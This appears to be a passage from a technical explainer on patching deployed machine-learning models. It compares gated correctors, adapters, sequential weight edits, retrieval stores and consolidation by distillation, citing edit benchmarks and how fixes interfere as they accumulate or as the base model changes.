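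The teacher's mistakes transfer too. Suppose there are two possible labels, the teacher is right 95% of the time, the student is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The teacher alone is right on 9.5% of inputs, and the student alone on 4.5%. If the correctors copied the teacher on every disagreement, the student's accuracy would rise to 95%, but it would get 5% of its previously correct answers wrong. An engineer could reduce these losses by accepting the teacher's label only when the teacher is confident, if its confidence reliably predicts its accuracy.

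### Apple's adapters

Apple has used adapters on a large scale. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a language model that runs on Apple devices and has about 3 billion weights, compressed to about two bits each. Developers could train LoRA adapters to specialise it for their own apps. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, this took 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. The base model could serve many apps, each with its own adapter.

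Each adapter took up about 160 MB. The model's 3 billion weights, at two bits each, need about 750 MB, so five adapters would have needed more space than the model itself. Apple advised developers to try better prompts or connections to outside tools before training an adapter. It also told them to test each adapter for safety, which is sensible because Fraser and colleagues found that LoRA training on harmless data can weaken refusals.

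An adapter worked only with the version of the base model it was trained for. To support several versions of the operating system, developers had to train one adapter for each version of the toolkit and keep them on a server, so that each device could download the matching one. An app could avoid routing errors by loading its own adapter, but its developer still had to retrain the adapter when Apple updated the model.

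Apple has since withdrawn this option. The last version of the toolkit does not work with version 27 or later of Apple's operating systems. A developer who asked for a new version in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* was told, without a reason, that Apple no longer supports custom adapters as of version 27.

Apple still uses its own adapters. In describing its third generation of models in 2026, Apple reports that specialised adapters run particular image-editing features, while the base image model handles ordinary image generation alone. The feature a user opens can therefore determine which adapter runs. The same generation includes a larger language model for devices, which has 20 billion weights but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. A small network selects groups of weights, called experts, for each prompt and periodically selects again as the model writes. Apple chose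 this schedule because devices cannot load experts from storage quickly enough to change them at every token. The experts are part of the base model, so removing them would leave it incomplete, whereas removing an adapter leaves the original model intact.

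## What happens when corrections accumulate or the base model changes?

Apple's developers had to retrain an adapter whenever the model beneath it changed, and most other add-on modules have the same weakness. Modules can also interfere with one another as their number grows. Suppose an operator attaches 1,000 gates, each of which opens by mistake on one normal input in 10,000. If the gates open independently, the probability that a normal input opens none of them is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90.5%, so about 9.5% of normal inputs open at least one. With 10,000 gates, about 63% do.

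If the gates open on a combined 9.5% of correct answers, the harm can outweigh the benefit. When the base model is 99% accurate, 10,000 inputs produce 100 errors and 9,900 correct answers, and the gates open on about 940 of the correct ones. Even if the correctors fixed all 100 errors, accuracy would fall unless their replacements were right in at least 840 of those 940 cases.

### When gates overlap

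Real gates rarely open independently. The share of normal inputs that trigger at least one of the 1,000 gates could range from 0.01%, if all the gates open on exactly the same inputs, to 10%, if no two ever open on the same input. Independence is therefore close to the worst case, and overlap reduces the number of inputs affected. Gates built from similar errors tend to overlap because their coefficients point in similar directions.

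When gates overlap, one input can open many of them, and their replacements may conflict. A dispatcher resolves the conflict by picking the gate whose stored error is most similar to the input. This doesn't reduce the number of false alarms if all the gates have the same threshold, because whenever any gate would open, the chosen gate would too.

Combined rates can be much lower than in this example. When Sutton and colleagues put 1,000 or 4,000 gates into one block, hardly any other prompts opened a gate.

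### Interference between fixes

In a jet-pack block, each row of the matrix W₁ detects one recorded prompt. Multiplying W₁ by its own transpose, written W₁W₁ᵀ, compares every detector with every recorded prompt in a single operation. If the engineer first scales each row to length 1, the entries are cosines. Suppose a block with three edits gives:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
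| Detector A | 1 | 0.997 | 0.31 |
| Detector B | 0.997 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Detector C | 0.31 | 0.28 | 1 |

The diagonal entries are always 1 because each detector matches its own prompt. An off-diagonal entry above the gate's threshold of 0.995 means that one edit's detector responds to another edit's prompt. Here prompt A also opens gate B. With the settings from Sutton and colleagues' experiments, gate B produces 9,970 − 9,950 = 20 instead of its usual 50, so the block adds 40% of B's correction to A's. This may be harmless if both edits supply the same answer, but it could spoil A's answer if the answers differ.

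Raising both thresholds to 0.998 would separate A from B, but each gate would open only within 3.6 degrees of its stored vector instead of 5.7 and miss more rewordings. The check also covers only recorded prompts. At a threshold of 0.995, two gates whose stored vectors are up to 11.5 degrees apart can both open for a new prompt halfway between them. To rule that out, the engineer has to look for entries above 0.98 instead of 0.995.

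In a cascade, each corrector treats the system before it as a new base model, so the fixes depend on their order. If an engineer removes an early corrector, the later ones receive signals from a system they were not built for.

Direct weight edits have no gate to switch them off, so they can interfere with unrelated questions. Suppose each edit applies 2% of its correction to an unrelated question. After 1,000 edits, these effects add up to about 63% of a full correction if they point in random directions, and to 20 full corrections if they all point the same way.

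### Long series of edits

Experiments show this damage clearly. *MEMOIR* (2025) compares gated methods with direct weight edits on Llama 3 8B, making the corrections one after another. In this table, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the model's weights directly, and the other three methods use gates:

| Method | Reliability after 100 edits | After 1,000 | After 7,000 | Locality after 100 edits | After 1,000 | After 7,000 |
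|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 91% | 84% | 2% | 94% | 56% | 0% |
| WISE | 62% | 66% | 59% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GRACE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MEMOIR | 96% | 94% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When direct edits fail, the model loses the corrections and also gets unrelated questions wrong. The gated methods preserved the unrelated answers but missed some of the inputs they should have corrected. After 15,000 edits, WISE gave the intended answer to only 43% of the edited questions, and GRACE to only 28% of the reworded versions.

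MEMOIR did better on rewordings, at 78%. For each edit, it records which of the model's internal signals were strongest, and its gate opens when a new prompt shares enough of them. Removing the gate after 1,000 edits lowered locality from 100% to 68%. These scores come from the testing procedure used in earlier editing papers. Yang and colleagues found that procedure far too generous, so the scores are better for comparing methods than for predicting how well they will work in deployment.

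*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* finds that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both fail within 2,000 edits on a similar Llama model, losing general language ability as well as the corrections. It traces the failure to growth in the edited weights. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the upper bound on this growth is proportional to the number of edits. For methods that account for earlier edits, the bound rises only logarithmically, so it is about ten times as high after 10,000 edits as after one.

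The paper's own method removes even the logarithmic growth. It keeps a running summary of all earlier edits in a fixed-size matrix and uses this to calculate the weights that would have resulted from making every edit at once. For the result to be exact, the engineer must keep the original weights and measure each new correction relative to them. The result can also be inexact when edits in one layer affect the corrections needed in the next.

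With this method, Qwen3-8B still gave 91% of the intended answers after 10,000 single edits, and its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after 1,000 edits. But locality, the share of answers to supposedly unrelated prompts that stayed the same, was only 11% after 1,000 edits and 9% after 10,000. On another set of questions, locality was about 37%. An operator who monitored only general benchmarks would have missed the changed answers.

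Earlier edits can help later ones. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied editors that rescale each weight change using a running mean and variance of the training signals. In a series of 20,000 edits, the last 10,000 worked better when the editor had made the first 10,000 than when it had skipped them. Without the rescaling, performance collapsed. Ma and colleagues explain that early edits help by making the running estimates more accurate.

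*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) describes the dilemma behind many of these designs. Protecting everything the model has learned requires a growing list of constraints, but relaxing the constraints allows earlier corrections or general abilities to decay.

### Half a million real updates

Most editing tests insert a few thousand artificial facts. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) uses eight successive batches totaling more than 500,000 question-answer pairs, based on real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE did not collapse, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy on the updated facts had fallen to the unedited model's level.

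Retrieval worked best. The system stored each updated question and its answer as a pair, found the two pairs whose questions were most similar to a new one, and gave them to the model as text. It answered the original questions almost perfectly and about 79% of the rewordings correctly. It helped little with questions that combined two facts, because the search found both facts only 10% of the time. Answering took at most twice as long as without retrieval.

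Storing facts outside the weights protects the model's other abilities, but retrieval also has a gate. The search decides which stored facts reach the model, and it gets less accurate as the store fills. In *WikiBigEdit*, accuracy on rewordings of older updates declined with every new batch. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) measured a steeper decline for structured facts extracted from Wikipedia. The search found the right fact 98% of the time among 100 facts, 88% among 1,000 and 46% among 16,309.

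### When the base model changes

A gate detects an error by its position among the base model's feature vectors. If the operator replaces the model, the new vectors may have a different number of dimensions, as they did between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, in which case the old gate cannot run.

A gate can also fail when an error's feature vector keeps its length but changes direction. Two networks can compute identical outputs with their internal units in a different order. If the error's vector was (3, 1) in the old network and is (1, 3) in the new one, the cosine between them is 0.6. A gate with a threshold of 0.995 stays closed, although the model makes the same mistake. Even light retraining can disable such a gate if it turns the vector by more than 5.7 degrees.

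*MEMOIR* relies on the layers before its memory staying frozen, so that the same prompt always produces the same internal record. Changes after the gate can also cause errors. A jet-pack correction is a vector that makes the remaining layers produce the right answer, and if those layers change, the same vector may produce a different answer. An always-on adapter can cause either problem, so attaching one may break existing gates even though the original weights stay the same. Correctors that read only the finished text, such as Aligner, do not depend on feature vectors, but a new model may make errors they have not learned to correct.

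The calculations for rebuilding can be quick. In the image experiment by Gorban and colleagues, even a multi-corrector with 300 clusters and 300 components took 37.7 seconds to build. For a jet-pack, the engineer has to recompute the mean from a sample of general text, run every recorded prompt through the new model, and search again for each correction vector. The operator needs to keep the original prompts and intended answers, because the old matrices are useless without the old model.

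Finding out what now needs correcting takes more work. The new model may already answer some recorded prompts correctly, so developers can remove those patches. It will also get some inputs wrong that the old model got right. These errors, called negative flips, do not appear in a log of the old model's errors.

The operator then has to measure false alarms again. Showing with 95% confidence that the combined rate is below one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 independent normal inputs with no false alarms. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 requires about 30,000.

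### When the world changes

The base model can stay the same while its inputs change. When a pedestrian detector that was used by day is also used at night, all the gates built from night-time mistakes can produce more false alarms at once, so an operator can't use the daytime false-alarm rate to predict the rate at night.

In their 2018 paper on neural ensembles, Gorban and colleagues point out that a fixed centre for the data is impossible under such drift, and they suggest a moving average. A simple version updates the centre c after each input x:

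- new c = (1 − a) × old c + a × x

With a = 0.01, the latest 69 inputs carry half the weight. The engineer must keep the uncentred error vectors and recalculate the gates as the centre moves. Moving the centre helps when all the inputs shift in the same direction. But as night driving becomes common, the centre moves closer to the night-time errors, which can make them harder to separate.

The right answer to a prompt can change over time. A patch that names a country's prime minister can become wrong after an election, even though its gate still opens for the right prompts. If the engineer adds a new jet-pack edit for the same prompt without deleting the old one, both gates open and the block adds both corrections. The W₁W₁ᵀ check would reveal the duplicate, but someone first has to notice that the old answer is out of date.

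### Consolidation

Gorban and colleagues expect new correctors to become less likely to succeed as old ones accumulate. They describe this as spending the "blessing of dimensionality" and compare it to technical debt, the future work that quick fixes in software create.

Under the excluded-ball theorem, the upper bound on the chance of any false alarm is k times as large with k gates as with one. At α = 0.8, each extra dimension reduces the bound by a factor of 1.6, so about five extra dimensions offset a tenfold increase in corrections. That hardly matters in dimension 100, but in dimension 20 the theorem covers about 120 correct cases with one gate and only 12 with ten.

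Their remedy is consolidation, which they call interiorisation. Gorban and colleagues set it out in *Augmented Artificial Intelligence*:

1. The base model and its correctors act as the teacher and label a large set of inputs. These can be real inputs supplemented by randomly generated ones.
2. A copy of the base model without correctors acts as the student and trains on those labels.
3. If the student has enough capacity, it absorbs the corrections and returns to service without the old correctors.

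They expect this to be much simpler than the original training, and to restore the high-dimensional structure that new correctors need. They propose the cycle in their papers but do not test it. The closest experiment in their 2018 work used a network with about 725,000 weights to check the pedestrian detections of a classifier with 2,016 weights. Small correcting networks built from the classifier's mistakes then improved its results on new video frames as well. The experiment shows that one system can label another's errors. It does not show that a model can absorb its correctors, because the classifier's own weights stayed fixed.

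Other researchers have tested similar ideas. In 2018 Jonathan Schwarz and colleagues proposed Progress & Compress, in which a temporary network learns each new task and a permanent network then learns to imitate it. A form of elastic weight consolidation protects older tasks. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues used context distillation to train a language model to answer without a long prompt much as it had answered with one. Neither method started from a collection of gated corrections.

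*WikiBigEdit* provides evidence about absorbing many updates into a model's weights, although the model learned from the right answers rather than from a corrected system. The researchers trained a small LoRA adapter on each batch of updates. This worked well for about 100,000 updates, but accuracy then fell to its original level or below. When they blended the adapter weights after each batch instead of just continuing the training, the model kept learning new facts through all eight batches and forgot little. Training on new updates sometimes improved the answers to older ones.

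Consolidation can miss edits if the training inputs are sampled at random, a problem these experiments avoid. A jet-pack edit activates only for one prompt and its closest variants, so a random sample would almost never include them, and the student would have nothing to learn the edit from. The operator has to add the prompts that caused the recorded errors, along with rewordings of them, to the training inputs. The student can also learn the correctors' false alarms. In the earlier example where a corrector fixed 40 errors and spoiled 9 correct answers, a perfect student would copy all 49 changes. Before training begins, a person could check the cases where the teacher and the original model disagree.

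Retraining also brings back the risks that correctors were meant to avoid, including lost abilities and weaker refusals. Replay and on-policy training can reduce these risks. Retraining also changes the model's features, so the operator must rebuild any remaining correctors. The operator can no longer undo an individual correction by deleting its module.

It is also uncertain whether consolidation makes future correction easier. When Paramonov and colleagues further trained a large image network on food images, it became more accurate, but added examples then fixed a smaller share of its errors. The remaining errors may have been harder to fix, but the result does not support the idea that retraining makes a model easier to correct.

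### Four practical cases

If a chatbot gives one harmful wrong answer, the operator needs to block that answer the same day. A gate that covers the whole topic and replaces the answer with a refusal is safer than a patch for the exact prompt, because the next user will probably word the question differently. GRACE, which uses narrow gates, fixed almost nothing under Yang and colleagues' realistic conditions. Some false refusals are acceptable for a short time. The operator can then test a narrower correction on many rewordings and include the case in the next planned retraining.

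Retraining is usually the better choice for a systematic weakness in reasoning, because thousands of patches would each cover one problem and leave the faulty method in place. Outside checkers such as Elimelech and colleagues' help a little but don't change how the model solves problems. Reinforcement learning changes the method itself, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments it greatly improved a Qwen model's scores on arithmetic puzzles without lowering its average on other tasks. A checker is still useful while training is under way, or when the operator cannot change the weights.

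A shop that adds a new product category to its image classifier can start with a corrector. It needs few examples and takes seconds to build, and the shop can remove it if the category disappears. How well it works depends on whether the classifier's existing features distinguish the new products. In the emotion experiment, for example, correctors recovered happy faces far better than angry ones. The shop should test the corrector on the new category and on the existing products that look most like it. If the corrector misses too many of the new products and the category is permanent, retraining is worthwhile.

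Facts that change weekly belong in an external store, where the operator can replace last week's answer instead of adding another correction. This keeps the store smaller and avoids conflicting entries. Retrieval is weaker when an answer depends on several updated facts, so the operator needs to test such questions separately. If looking facts up takes too long, the best-supported alternative is to train an adapter on each batch of updates and blend its weights, but this makes a wrong fact harder to remove.
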